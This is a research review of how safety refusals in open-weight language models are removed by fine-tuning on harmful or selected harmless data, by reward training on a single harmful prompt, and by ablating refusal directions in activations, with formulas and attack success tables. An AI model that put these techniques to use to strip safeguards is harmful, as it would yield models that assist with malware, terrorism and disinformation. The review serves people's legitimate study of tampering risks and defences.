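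Models were usually safer when their safety data was less similar to the fine-tuning data. With 5,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on Alpaca gave unsafe answers to 44.7% of harmful requests if its safety data was similar to Alpaca, and to 39.7% if it was not. For the 13-billion-parameter model trained on dialogue summaries, the figures were 80.3% and 70.0%. But in several comparisons, the random set left the model less safe than the most similar set did, and in one test with harmful examples, the least similar set did worst.

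The amount of safety data made a bigger difference than similarity. After training on Alpaca, the smaller model's rate of unsafe answers was 56.3% with 1,000 random safety examples, 41.3% with 5,000 and 32.3% with the full set of about 7,700. Similarity is therefore a plausible factor but a weak predictor of how much damage a particular dataset will do. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also includes similarity in a theoretical analysis of how far fine-tuning can improve a model's capabilities without reducing its safety.

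#### From refusing to complying

Harmful examples train a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Harmless data can do the same if the model wrongly refuses some harmless requests and the dataset supplies ordinary answers to them. Wang and colleagues found that this shift from refusing to complying carries over to harmful requests only when two conditions both hold.

The shift must be large, so the model must initially have a strong tendency to refuse the training requests. The data must also offer no shortcut. If the training requests share an obvious surface feature, the model can learn to answer requests with that feature and keep refusing the rest. One comparison used two datasets with the same harmless answers, and Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 94% of the requests in the first and 91% of those in the second. The first allowed a shortcut, and after training on it the model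 answered only 5% of AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase. After training on the second, which allowed no shortcut, it answered 69% without a refusal phrase. A third dataset also allowed no shortcut, but the model initially refused only 33% of its requests, and after training it answered only 11% of AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the shift by making four datasets of 100 items each, with identical answers but different requests. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests. After training on each dataset, its mean harmfulness scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the original requests, the score was 1.00.

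This account helps explain why ordinary data often does little damage. Models rarely refuse everyday requests, so training on them turns few refusals into compliance. But it does not fully explain why the selected Alpaca set from He and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B somewhat more harmful than ordinary data did, since the model initially refused only 2% of the requests in that set.

The evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. Each condition in the first experiment had only one training run. As a control, Wang and colleagues paired their designed requests with refusals instead of answers, expecting the model to stay safe. The model refused all the harmful requests, but it also refused at least two-thirds of harmless ones, so the control could not test the explanation. Comparing weight changes gave only slight support. Across all the weights they examined, training on designed data produced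 changes barely more similar to those from harmful data than training on ordinary data did.

### Can harmless data replace harmful data?

An attacker needs no harmful data in the training set, but early work on selecting harmless examples that weaken safety training still used some harmful data for the selection. Luxi He and colleagues needed ten harmful examples to find the damaging harmless ones, though the model never trained on those ten. Guan and colleagues later made the selection without any harmful examples.

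How well harmless data removes safety training depends on the model. On Llama 2 7B, 100 selected harmless items worked as well as 100 harmful ones. Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of data on newer and mostly smaller models. The models' mean harmfulness scores on AdvBench are below. The selected items come from He and colleagues, and the 2023 designed items are based on those of Qi and colleagues.

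| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary items | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Selected items | 1.20 | 1.59 | 1.04 |
| Designed items from 2023 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Designed items from 2026 | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
| Harmful examples | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

The older selected and designed datasets had little effect on these models. The team's own designed data was much more effective, but it raised the mean score above 1, the score for a clear refusal, by only about 30% to 50% as much as harmful examples did. Checking only for refusal phrases would have hidden this gap. After training on the team's data, Llama 3.1 8B answered 94% of AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase, but its mean score was only 2.82.

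The table may understate what selected data can do, because Wang and colleagues trained with LoRA. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA could not change the refusal behavior of some models, so they adjusted all the weights instead. Even so, someone who has downloaded a model has little reason to use harmless data, because a few harmful examples take less effort and work better. Harmless data is mainly useful to an attacker who must get a dataset past a provider's screening.

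The loss of general ability can be severe. Guan and colleagues measured it with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following scored out of 10. Llama 2 7B scored 5.40 before fine-tuning, 3.85 after the selected Alpaca items and 3.48 after the selected Dolly items. These are losses of 29% and 36%, well above the 10% that TamperBench allows on its own exam. Random items lowered the score further, to 3.61 for Alpaca and 2.91 for Dolly, so the selection did not cause the loss. Fine-tuning on harmful examples lowered the score to 3.62.

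Models can retain narrow skills better. When He and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 100 selected mathematics problems, its accuracy on such problems rose from 18.4% to 21.0%, and it complied fully with 53.4% of harmful requests. After training on the 1,000 items designed by Guo and colleagues, the Gemma 2 models largely kept their ability to write database queries, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model lost much of that ability. Models generally lost more on harder tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 3.5% of harmless requests after training on their designed data, compared with 3.0% before, but they did not test the quality of its answers.

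## Training on a prompt with no written answer

Fine-tuning on examples, harmful or harmless, requires someone to supply the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so an attacker needs only harmful requests and a way to score the answers. In a Microsoft study from February 2026, a single request was enough.

### Learning from scores

The studies below mostly use a version of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the method compares each answer's score only with the others in its group. An answer with score rᵢ has the advantage

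Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.7. The mean is 0.2, and the advantages are about −0.7, −0.7, −0.3 and 1.7. Training makes the fourth answer more probable and, in most versions of the method, the other three less probable. The judge only has to score the answers, not write a better one or explain what was wrong with a bad one.

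The training procedure is the same whatever behavior the scores reward. *InvThink* (2025), a method for making models safer, uses GRPO with a reward of 1 minus the highest risk score that a moderation system gives the answer. One variant subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model refuses a request that a judge considers safe, which discourages it from refusing everything. If answers that carry out harmful requests get high scores instead, the same training makes the model refuse less often. Microsoft describes its own attack as a common safety-training technique with a changed reward.

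The model learns from scores only if they differ within a group. When every answer is the same flat refusal, every advantage is zero and the scores don't change the model. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, proved more generally that the size of the update is at most proportional to the square root of the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. This limit did not protect OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, which complied with practically none of the AdvBench requests before training. Microsoft's researchers removed its refusals by training it on requests from that same collection. This probably worked because the scores were graded, so a hesitant refusal that included some background could score slightly higher than a flat one.

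### One prompt and fifteen models

In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. They trained each model once on a set of AdvBench requests and once on a single prompt, without supplying answers in either case. The single prompt was a fairly mild request for disinformation that mentions no violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

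The effect spread far beyond disinformation. GPT-OSS-20B originally complied with 13% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, mostly in milder categories such as medical and legal advice. After training on the one prompt, it complied with 93%. The original model complied with no requests in 25 of the 44 categories, while the tampered model complied with at least 60% in every category. For fake news, the category closest to the training prompt, compliance rose from 20% to 100%. For malware it rose from 0% to 90%, and for terrorism from 0% to 70%. Each category has only ten requests, so the rates for individual categories are rough.

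Russinovich and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that also need no written answers. Abliteration removes a refusal direction from the model, and TwinBreak uses pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to find and delete safety-related parameters. The table shows attack success rates for GPT-OSS-20B, which TwinBreak's public code does not support.

| Test | Original | One prompt | Full prompt set | Abliteration |
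|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 13% | 93% | 91% | 70% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% | 86% | 98% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% | 87% | 98% |
| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% | 77% | 96% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% | 61% | 18% |

Abliteration did slightly better than the single prompt on three of the five tests. It did much worse on StrongREJECT, whose standard scoring rewards specific and convincing answers. This is unsurprising because the judge in the Microsoft study also rewarded detail, whereas abliteration only stops the model from refusing. But even the single-prompt model scored only about half as high on StrongREJECT as on the other tests, which suggests that many of its answers complied without being very useful.

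The team scored each method across all the models by multiplying the attack success rate by the share of general ability that the model kept. A model that answers 90% of harmful requests and keeps 90% of its ability would score 81%. The average scores were 79% for training on the single prompt, 81% for training on the full prompt set, 69% for abliteration and 58% for TwinBreak. The comparison somewhat favors the new method. The team tuned its own training for each model family but downloaded ready-made abliterated models, and TwinBreak's average leaves out the five models that its code does not support.

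Most models kept their general ability to within a few percent. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 58.5% over six tests before training on one prompt and 59.3% after, but its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 69% to 59%. A rise from 49% to 55% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, helped offset that drop. The training prompt, a request for disinformation, is unlikely to have taught the model general knowledge, so the rise probably came from a change in how it responds to exam questions.

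#### Changes inside the model

The training also made a model rate harmful requests as less harmful. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 SORRY-Bench requests from 0 to 9, before and after training on the single prompt. The mean rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the requests received a lower rating. The team takes this as a sign that the model's internal sense of harm has shifted. However, a model that has learned to go along with harmful requests might also call them less harmful while still representing the harm internally, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which happened.

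Researchers examined the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly, estimating a small set of refusal-related directions in the original model and another in the tampered one. The original model refused all 42 harmful requests. It refused 28.6% of them after the researchers removed its own directions, and 61.9% when they instead removed the directions taken from the tampered model. The two sets overlap but are not the same, so the training seems to have altered the model's refusal mechanism without erasing it.

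Results on an image generator were weaker. The team trained a safety-tuned version of Stable Diffusion on 200 sexual prompts, which raised its rate of harmful images for such prompts from 56% to nearly 90%. Training on ten prompts had a similar effect. But the change carried over only weakly to violent and disturbing images. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that a language model already has the knowledge it was trained to refuse to share, while an image model may have to learn some harmful concepts from scratch.

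### Rewards compared with written answers

Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the same 4,000 harmful requests. One version of each model imitated written answers, and the other wrote its own answers and learned from a harmfulness score. The experiment is too large to show the effect of tiny datasets, but it isolates the effect of replacing written answers with scores. The team ran imitation at three strengths, and the table uses the one that produced the most harm on StrongREJECT. Harm is the share of StrongREJECT answers that a classifier judged unsafe, and math is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

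| Model | Harm before | Harm, imitation | Harm, rewards | Math before | Math, imitation | Math, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9.3% | 65.2% | 72.5% | 81.0% | 36.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.8% | 68.1% | 78.6% | 89.4% | 49.4% | 89.2% |
| Ministral 8B | 20.1% | 70.9% | 83.7% | 73.0% | 43.2% | 75.0% |

Reward training damaged safety more than imitation did, and it barely reduced mathematical ability. The two methods also differed on harmful questions that require specialist knowledge. Qwen2.5 7B answered 65.3% of these correctly after reward training and at most 52.1% after imitation.

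Imitation did not always reduce ability this much. At the gentlest setting, it brought Ministral's harm rate to 69.0% and left the model's mathematics score intact at 74.2%, although the model lost about 9% of its score on MMLU-Pro. The two Qwen models had harm rates of about 30% at the gentlest setting.

The difference is likely because reward training uses sentences the model wrote itself. These sentences are already fairly probable, so making them more probable changes the weights less than training the model to copy someone else's style. Fraser and colleagues saw something similar with harmless data, where training on a model's own answers did less damage than training on the original ones. Reward training also usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model.

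### Where the missing information comes from

The judge, not the single prompt, determines whether training makes the model comply or refuse. With a reward like the one in *InvThink*, the same disinformation prompt would train a model to refuse. To train a model to comply, the judge has to recognize a compliant and useful answer, and it learns to do this from data.

The judge used by Feng and colleagues was a small model already trained on a large corpus of safe and unsafe question-answer pairs, the kind of material an attacker would otherwise use for imitation. Russinovich and colleagues used a general-purpose commercial model with written instructions, so the judge's ability to tell a refusal from a detailed answer came from its developer's training. In both cases, the judge's earlier training met part of the data requirement that the attacker's dataset would otherwise have had to meet.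 The content of the harmful answers still comes from the attacked model's pretraining.

This helps explain why the number of prompts mattered so little. On three models, Russinovich and colleagues repeatedly halved the prompt set until one prompt remained, and the attack stayed strong throughout. Each additional prompt repeated the same training signal from the judge.

Training with rewards still spares an attacker from needing written harmful answers. A judge can score any number of models' answers to any number of prompts, and capable general-purpose models are easy to obtain. But written harmful answers are easy to find too, since public datasets contain thousands and ten can be enough. The better reason to prefer rewards is that the tampered model stays more capable than one trained on written answers.

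The shift also matters to companies that train models for customers. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Bait*, attacked GPT-OSS-20B through Tinker, a commercial service where the customer supplies the prompts and the function that scores the answers. For as little as $20, they raised the model's harmfulness score, as rated by another model, from 0.3 to 79.2 on HarmBench and from 0.2 to 67.7 on AdvBench. The scoring function received only final answers, yet in one example they give, the model also switched from planning a refusal to planning an answer in its written reasoning. As a defense, they propose that the provider mix known harmful answers in with the model's own and check whether the customer's function scores them higher.

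The single unlabeled prompt in the Microsoft study asks for something that a safety-trained model is supposed to refuse, so the result does not belong with those on benign data. A harmless prompt would probably work less well, even with the same judge, because few of the sampled responses would be refusals and the scores would mostly separate detailed answers from brief ones. The main single-prompt results all use the same request, so it is unclear how many other harmful requests would work as well.

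### Plain running text

An even less demanding attack would train the model on ordinary prose, such as encyclopedia articles, with no requests, answers or judge. Apparently nobody has yet shown that such training removes a model's refusals. Three studies come close to showing this, but each measured something else.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the most suggestive result. The researchers applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous material, to models with 6.9 billion parameters. When they then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the safeguard quickly stopped working. Models that had never learned the dangerous material, because it had been filtered out of their pretraining data, did not acquire it. The tests measured knowledge related to biological threats, mainly with multiple-choice questions. They did not measure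 whether a model refuses harmful requests, and circuit breaking may be easier or harder to undo than refusal training.

Some safeguards may take only a little text to undo. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied unlearning, which aims to delete hazardous knowledge from a finished model. Fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous capabilities that one leading unlearning method had supposedly removed. This shows that the deletion was shallow, but a model can still refuse to share knowledge it has.

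In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on up to 250,000 plain documents per language to teach them languages such as Amharic and Tamil. The models became worse at following English instructions. Restoring parts of the original models recovered 13 to 14 points on IFEval, so the loss was at least that large. Scores on tests of truthfulness and toxic text mostly improved, but Llama 3.1 lost 14 points on truthfulness. None of these tests contains harmful requests that a model should refuse. The team also updated only some of the layers and expanded the models' vocabulary, so the results may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning.

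Wang and colleagues traced the damage from harmless data to a shift from refusing requests to answering them. If that explanation is right, running text should do little harm, because an encyclopedia article contains no request to refuse or answer. But the loss of instruction following shows that training on running text can weaken what a model learned in post-training, which includes refusal. A simple, direct test would be to fine-tune a safety-trained chat model on increasing amounts of running text and measure how often it gives useful answers to harmful requests.

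## Removing refusal through activation directions

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from a chat model's activations can stop most of its refusals without the training that every method described so far requires.

### The refusal direction and its removal

For each token, a chat model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Call this list x. The refusal direction comes from the difference between two averages:

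r = (average x over harmful prompts) − (average x over harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which has length 1 and indicates only a direction. Directional ablation subtracts from x whatever part of it lies along that direction:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The product r̂ · x is the distance that x extends along r̂. Arditi and colleagues do this subtraction at every layer and for every token, so that no layer can restore the removed component.

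Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average activation is (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives the direction (1, 0). An activation of (3, 2) has a component of 3 along this direction, and ablation removes it, leaving (0, 2). The second number, which stands for everything else the model represents about the prompt, stays the same. The first number is now zero for every prompt, so later layers can no longer use it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

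Ablation also changes the activations for harmless prompts. In the example, the harmless average moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1) because the formula sets the first number to zero rather than to its usual harmless value of 1. This is one way removing refusal can affect answers to ordinary questions.

Adding r to the activations reverses the process. Adding r = (2, 0) to the harmless average (1, 1) gives (3, 1), the harmful average. If the direction controls refusal, a model altered this way should refuse harmless requests.

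### Tests on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction from the models' activations lowered refusal on 100 harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The team concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

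Changing the weights once so that no part of the network can write anything along r̂ has exactly the same effect as subtracting that direction while the model runs. The team tested six models altered this way on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the attack success rate with and without each model's default system prompt.

| Model | With system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
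| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Anyone who runs the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the right-hand column better measures what an attacker could achieve. But the left-hand column complicates the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. The Llama 2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, and with it in place the altered models still withheld most of the harmful answers, so some other mechanism must be able to produce safe behavior without the direction. Further tests suggested that the wording of the guidelines does not fully explain the difference between the two model families.

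The experiments also leave open what the direction represents. The original models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones, so the two groups of prompts differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them. The difference between the groups' average activations can't separate these two properties. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead, or might have no simple meaning.

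The same direction may be involved in some jailbreaks. The team found a string of characters that made Qwen 1.8B comply with harmful requests when they added it to the end. The string reduced the model's activations along the refusal direction to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. This test covered only one string and one small model.

### How much data the method needs

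The researchers used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to calculate the averages and 32 more of each to choose among the candidate directions, for a total of 320. The harmful prompts came from four public collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca. None had an answer attached. Fewer prompts can be enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) calculated its averages from 32 prompts of each kind and used a separate set to choose where to intervene.

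The method still needs data. Someone has to sort the prompts into harmful and harmless, and these labels determine which direction the method finds. It needs more prompts than fine-tuning, for which Qi and colleagues used only ten harmful examples, but each of those ten came with a written answer. Labels are much easier to supply than answers, and public collections already provide them.

The choice of harmless prompts can also matter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites work by Valentin Petrov in which harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones did not produce a working refusal direction.

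More elaborate versions of the method use more data. Young calculated directions from 400 prompts of each kind and used another 100 of each to search automatically for the most effective edit. In each trial, the search counted how many of the model's answers contained refusal phrases. It therefore also relied on judging answers, though much more crudely than a judge model does in reinforcement learning.

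The basic method therefore requires some data, but no answers and no training. It is also not especially cheap. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5, and a month later Volkov fine-tuned a model of that size for less than $2.50.

### Several directions in larger models

Later studies have tested whether one direction is enough. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, compared the difference-between-averages method with one that finds several directions at once. The study tested four Qwen3 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and one older Qwen2.5 model, which does not. An attack counted as successful only if the model agreed to answer and provided harmful information. The table shows the success rates.

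| Model | Unaltered | Difference between averages | Three directions | Five directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Removing one direction worked on the two smallest Qwen3 models but had little effect on the two largest. The best single direction from any of the methods brought the 8-billion-parameter model to only 23%, so the problem was not just with using the difference between averages. Removing random directions did not explain the results either, since taking out as many as ten left the refusal rates of the two largest models unchanged, although it made the smallest model more compliant.

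Size alone is unlikely to explain the Qwen3 models' resistance. Arditi and colleagues reached 78% on a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters by removing one direction. The Qwen3 models are newer and were built to reason, and either difference could matter more than their size. The 14-billion-parameter model also resisted the removal of five directions. Its refusal may be spread over more than five directions, or the method may have failed to find the right ones.

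The additional directions also have different effects from the first. When Winninger left the first direction in place and removed only the others, the attack became much weaker. Adding the first direction to the activations for harmless requests made the 8-billion-parameter model refuse them, as in the 2024 experiments. Adding the second caused some refusals but soon turned the output into nonsense, and adding the other three had no clear effect. There is good evidence that removing one direction is not always enough, but much weaker evidence that each additional direction controls refusal on its own.

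Winninger considers measurement the study's most serious limitation. Two judge models graded the answers, and changing a judge's instructions can change its scores. Even human graders would find some answers hard to grade, such as bomb-making instructions with soap as the main ingredient.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, which may happen because they lack a necessary ability or piece of information, or because the request assumes that they have a body. Joad and colleagues calculated separate directions for 11 datasets covering safety refusals, these other refusals, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen 7B chat model.

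The directions in Gemma were clearly different from one another. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, most pairs had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to 0. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to directions for refusals due to missing abilities or information.

Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the models refused. Refusals of both harmful and harmless requests increased. The directions differed in the form of refusal they produced. For instance, one led to statements about policy and another to requests for more information.

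Removing the directions showed a difference between them that adding them had not. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests that called for another kind of refusal. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 datasets suppressed refusals much more broadly.

These results narrow the original claim but don't contradict it. Arditi and colleagues used harmful prompts to find their direction, so it captured refusals on safety grounds. An attacker who wants harmful answers has little need to remove other kinds of refusal. A model that still refuses when it lacks information may even be more useful to the attacker than one that makes up an answer.

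### A partial failure on Llama

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed a single direction from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of harmful requests they refused fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo 3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama 3.1.

Removing the direction also affected Llama's moral judgment. On 48 scenarios in which the model had to choose between two judgments, its accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.604. Removing random directions of the same size left it at about 0.75. The changes in OLMo (from 0.75 to 0.79) and Qwen (from 0.875 to 0.812) were no larger than removing random directions could produce.

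Reblitz-Richardson proposes that Llama's refusals draw on a broad range of moral information, while OLMo's depend mainly on a narrower signal that a request is harmful. If so, removing refusal from Llama would also disturb the information it uses for moral judgments. The evidence is limited because the most detailed tests covered only OLMo and the models differ in many other ways.

The partial failure also does not show that Llama 3.1 resists directional ablation in general. Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of only one layer, while the original method edits all of them. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) edited every layer of the same model and reduced its refusal rate from 98.4% to 9.9%, though on a different set of requests.

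Removing the refusal direction can even increase refusals, depending on how it is done. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson left OLMo's weights alone and subtracted the direction from the activations of a single layer. Out of 100 harmful requests, the model now refused 78 instead of 62. It started refusing 33 requests and stopped refusing 17, but in all 17 cases its reply steered away from what was requested. The claim that refusal depends on one direction is therefore best understood as applying to removal of that direction throughout the network.

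### Comparison with fine-tuning

In April 2026, Halloran compared directional ablation with fine-tuning on three instruction-tuned models that answer directly and three reasoning models built on them or on closely related models. Halloran fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,000 items, 2% of them harmful examples and the rest passages from books, and removed the refusal direction from another copy. The table shows refusal rates on the StrongREJECT requests and the average relative loss on seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

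| Model | Refusal before | Refusal, fine-tuned | Refusal, ablated | Ability lost, fine-tuned | Ability lost, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4% | 24.6% | 38.7% | 11.8% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4% | 24.9% | 9.9% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5% | 50.8% | 22.4% | 16.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2% | 34.8% | 70.6% | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4% | 21.7% | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
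| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3% | 28.8% | 26.5% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Each method removed more refusal than the other on three of the six models. Ablation reduced refusal by an average of 29% on the reasoning models, compared with 74% on the instruction-tuned ones. Two of the reasoning models refused fewer than half of the requests before ablation, which left less refusal to remove. But the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B refused 81.2% before ablation and 70.6% after. Together with Winninger's results on larger Qwen3 models, this suggests that ablating one direction is often not enough to remove refusal from Qwen3 models when they reason before answering.

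Ablation preserved general ability much better than fine-tuning, with an average loss of 2.2% against 13.4%. The difference was greatest in following precise instructions. Llama 3.1 scored 79.9% on IFEval before the changes, 30.9% after fine-tuning and 80.3% after ablation.

The fine-tuned models also made more factual errors. When they summarized long conversations, the share of summaries that contradicted the source rose by an average of 41 points after fine-tuning, but fell by about 2 points after ablation. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, errors rose by 8.9 points after fine-tuning and 3.6 points after ablation.

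Arditi and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2024. In the largest model from each of five families, ablation changed scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics by at most 1.5 points, but it lowered every model's TruthfulQA score by 1.0 to 3.5 points. They point out that TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which a model might ordinarily refuse to answer or hedge on. The decline may therefore be a direct result of removing refusal rather than a sign of wider damage.

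Halloran concludes that ablation is the more dangerous method, but compares it with only one kind of fine-tuning. Book passages made up 98% of the training data, so much of the damage may come from learning to continue prose rather than learning to comply. Other kinds of training can do far less damage, as the reward training by Feng and colleagues did.

A low refusal rate also does not mean that the answers are useful, as the low StrongREJECT score of the ablated GPT-OSS-20B in the Microsoft study showed. Halloran tested usefulness by having a judge decide whether answers to 1,000 requests would help with a cyberattack. The ablated copy of each model scored higher than the fine-tuned copy, but by less than 3 points in four of the six cases. Some models had little room to improve on this test. The unaltered Llama 3.1, for example, already scored 98.1%.

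### Newer models and their predecessors

The developer of a recent removal method claims that standard directional ablation works easily on older models but is "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. In November 2026, Young tested this claim on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same developer.

Young applied three direction-based methods to each model and a fourth to the smallest pair. Young also applied arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), the method behind the claim, which changes the weights so that harmful prompts produce internal outputs similar to those for harmless prompts, without estimating a direction. Young ran 100 trials of each method to find its best edit, and limited how much the edit could change the first word of the model's answers to harmless prompts. The table shows the share of 972 new harmful prompts that the models refused, as classified by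 a judge model, with the older release first in each cell.

| Pair | Unedited | Direction-based methods, average | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31.3% → 42.1% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61.4% → 66.1% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21.5% → 58.3% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14.5% → 13.2% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
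| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 24.8% → 42.1% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

Refusal was harder to remove from some newer models, but not all. In the OLMo pair, much more refusal survived in the newer model under the direction-based methods, but not under ARA. In the larger Qwen pair, ARA lost more of its effectiveness than the direction-based methods did. In the Mistral pair, removal was about as effective on both models, although the newer one refused more before editing.

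Some of the differences may be due to chance. Young repeated each search on the smallest pair with a different random seed, and the share of refused prompts changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14-point difference between the two models after ARA disappeared in the repeat runs. Only the increase in the OLMo pair under the direction-based methods was clearly larger than this variation under both of Young's estimates of it.

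The results also depended on the test prompts. For the Gemma pair, the average increase in refusals under the direction-based methods came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code. The newer model refused these requests 49 percentage points more often than the older one, but it refused the 772 prompts from public benchmarks 7 points less often.

The Gemma 4 results also show that testing only one method can be misleading. The simplest method, based on the difference between averages, failed. The edited model refused 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than the original, while the same model refused only 0.6% after ARA.

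A model may resist a particular edit for reasons other than better safety training. In the Gemma and OLMo models, a rescaling step lets part of the removed direction back into the residual stream. When Young corrected one of the methods for this, refusal fell in all four models, but the correction also lowered Gemma 4's average score on five tests of ability by 21.4 points, with a 53-point drop on one of them, a coding test.

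Such losses were unusual. Across the 42 models in Young's main comparison, the average change in ability ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Nearly all of these models also refused fewer harmless requests than before, which many users would consider an improvement. Limiting how much the first word of an answer changed did not reliably protect ability, because an edit can leave the beginning of an answer intact and still damage the rest.

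An attacker could reduce refusal further than Young's own edits did. Altered versions of many open-weight models are already available online, and four of the eight that Young tested refused less than Young's best edit to the same model. A public version of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the harmful prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit. The newer OLMo model, Olmo 3.1 32B, had shown the clearest resistance to the direction-based methods, but a public version of it refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8% for Young's best edit. The average ability of these public versions was within a point of the originals'.

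## Why so little data is enough

Pretraining gives a model its abilities, and safety training mostly governs when the model uses them. Changing when a model uses an ability should take much less data than teaching the ability. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change by fine-tuning all the weights of two chat models on 100 ordinary Alpaca items, then testing the models on the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 study and on three exams.

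| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 6.2% → 75.4% | 7.3% → 63.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.6% → 55.0% | 74.3% → 69.7% |
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 83.7% → 75.3% | 85.9% → 85.2% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 82.2% → 70.4% | 81.7% → 74.5% |

Qwen lost most of its refusals but little of its ability. Llama also lost a fifth of its MMLU score, so its training did wider damage.

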